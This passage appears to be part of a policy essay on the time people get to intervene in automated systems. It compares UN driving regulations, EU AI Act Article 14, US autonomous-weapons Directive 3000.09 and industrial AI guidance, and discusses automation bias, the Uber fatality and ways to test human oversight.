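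If a driver responds to the demand to take over only by holding the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is paying attention before it gives up control. Looking mainly at the road ahead counts as paying attention. This check guards against handing control to a driver who grabs the wheel while sleepy, but not to one who is watching the road and hasn't yet understood the traffic.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because other drivers may hit a car standing in a motorway lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

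### The newer UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include a regulation provisionally numbered 185. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

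The forum approved a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Each manufacturer must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both drafts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

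Some automated driving systems still need a person, whom the rules call a fallback user. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, the system must verify that this user is ready before it hands over control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled, safer state.

Drivers could get more time under a safety case than under a fixed rule. If a car can predict the end of its operating area a minute ahead, there is no reason to delay the signal until the last ten seconds. But a manufacturer could also justify a short warning period with response times from alert volunteers who expected the signal, much as Boeing relied on simulator tests that were easier than a real fault. An authority reviewing a safety case should therefore ask what the test drivers were doing when the signal came and how long the slowest took to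 respond.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and border control as well as safety components in products such as machinery. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

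The article sets no minimum time for any of this, even for a stop button on a system that causes harm in two seconds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists badly timed interventions and too little reaction time among the ways people lose control.

The word "effectively" may fill part of this gap. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the word makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider whose measures fail in practice does not comply. On that reading, a system that acts before anyone can understand what it is doing would break the law unless its design allowed for earlier oversight. But a court would have to decide case by case how much time is enough, unless the technical standards that accompany the Act give a method for determining it.

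The rule in Article 14 that comes closest to a true consent gate covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would catch 60 percent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84 percent. They would catch fewer if both deferred to the same similarity score. The law also lets governments waive the second check where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

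These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Human judgement over the use of force

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Commanders and operators can therefore exercise much of it through pre-authorization, hours or days before the weapon fires.

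The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. If a weapon fires by itself under supervision, the operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This is the right kind of timing condition because it ties the deadline to the harm, but the directive sets no number of seconds and leaves the Pentagon to work out how long an operator needs.

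The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, provided the systems do not target people. Operators of these systems have the least time to use a veto. The Patriot shootdowns show how dangerous that can be when friendly aircraft are nearby.

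Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and cite a definition that requires people to be able to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". They note that the concept has no agreed definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The phrase "appropriate levels" is open to the same criticism.

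### AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and power lines. They advise plant owners to keep people in the loop for important decisions and to make sure an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. They also warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants, and that operators may lose the skills they need to work without the AI.

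This advice is sensible, but it is not binding and includes no method for owners to check whether a person in the loop has time to decide. Existing rules would require a nuclear plant to work that out, but a water company with no comparable rule could follow the guidance by adding an approval screen to an action that must happen within 20 seconds.

The table compares the texts.

| Rule | Who must be able to intervene | Time to intervene | If nobody intervenes |
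|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure | The car stops |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | The fallback user, if the system needs one | No quantitative requirement in the draft | The vehicle moves to a safer state |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the organisation using the system assigns | No figure | No general default |
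| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Before unacceptable damage, for supervised weapons | The weapon may fire within its approved limits |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Plant operators | No figure | The plant should keep running safely if the AI fails |

Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify how long the overseer should have to respond, or what the system should do if they do not. The second omission may matter more. Under Regulation 157, a driver who never responds is tolerable because the car then stops. An AI system that continues when its overseer does not respond needs a much more reliable overseer than one that waits for approval, but the Act treats both systems the same way.

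### Can anyone enforce a duty about automation bias?

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty will be hard to enforce, partly because it falls only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") controls the workload, the training and the number of staff. If a bank gives each overseer 400 credit decisions a day, a better warning from the provider will not give them time to read the files.

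Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should also oblige deployers to address automation bias where they control its causes. This is plausible, since overseers who have no time to think are poorly supported, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad approval does not show that the overseer was deferring to the machine, since careful people also make mistakes. Psychologists detect this bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but re-creating a workplace for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including the time stamps on each decision.

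Time stamps are better evidence that an overseer didn't read a file than that they did. If a file takes a minute to read and the overseer typically approves it after 6 seconds, the overseer usually isn't reading the whole file. A typical approval time of two minutes would allow enough time to read it, but the overseer may have been doing something else.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer against which to judge the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result might be deferring to the system, or might have judged that a difference of one candidate in such a small group is no evidence of unfairness. EU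 discrimination law does not use the provider's threshold, so even a judge could not settle the matter by checking the numbers.

The duty could also make overseers too distrustful of the system. A provider worried about fines might show so many warnings about its own system that overseers reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human errors to machine errors that people fail to stop. Applicants whom an overseer wrongly refuses may not share that preference.

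A provider may also avoid Article 14 altogether. The Act exempts some systems that only assist a human assessment, and providers judge whether their own systems qualify. But people often adopt such a system's suggestions, as the experiments on experts showed. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

### Do oversight rules excuse flawed systems?

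Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight that most of them require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because agencies can justify adopting an unreliable algorithm, and leaving it unfixed, by saying that a person will catch its mistakes.

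In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for an accident, often despite having had only limited control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

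In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise the danger until about a second before. It alerted the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, too late for the warning to be useful. The driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

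However, the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Elish's argument is therefore strongest where the person had no real chance to act. The driver and the company can both be at fault if the driver could have acted but the job made inattention likely.

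### Accountability, contestability and tests

One reply is that removing the duty to oversee would leave nobody accountable. Liu and Xu argue that human control gives a clear basis for assigning responsibility, because people can show that they met their obligations at the critical stage. This answers Elish only if legal responsibility also depends on whether people had time to meet those obligations.

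Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way an approved car drives while it is driving itself. That immunity can end after the car issues a transition demand, but only once a set period has passed, and the Act requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must also deal safely with a person who fails to respond. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. Regulation 157 requires cars to record the interactions between system and driver, so a court can check when the car issued the demand.

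Others defend human review because it gives people a way to contest a decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made solely by automated means and, where it permits them, usually gives people the right to have a person reconsider. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under a 2023 ruling by the EU's top court on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even when an employee can overrule it. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

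An appeal also avoids the time pressure of the original decision, because the reviewer can take a week. But it helps only when the harm is reversible, as when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, and not when a car or a missile hits someone.

The most direct reply to Green is one he recommends himself, which is to test the oversight before relying on it. Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to show evidence that its form of human oversight works and then put the plan through public review. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly for every high-risk system. As a cheaper option, they suggest a checklist based on current research, which standards bodies could update as the evidence changes.

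Testing a single gate need not be impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for reviewers to catch, and an organisation could plant 50 over several weeks of normal work. If reviewers stopped at least 45 in time, the organisation could be about 95 percent confident that they would catch more than 80 percent of errors of that kind. A late refusal would count as a miss, so the test would measure timing and judgement together. A regulator could require the test first for irreversible actions.
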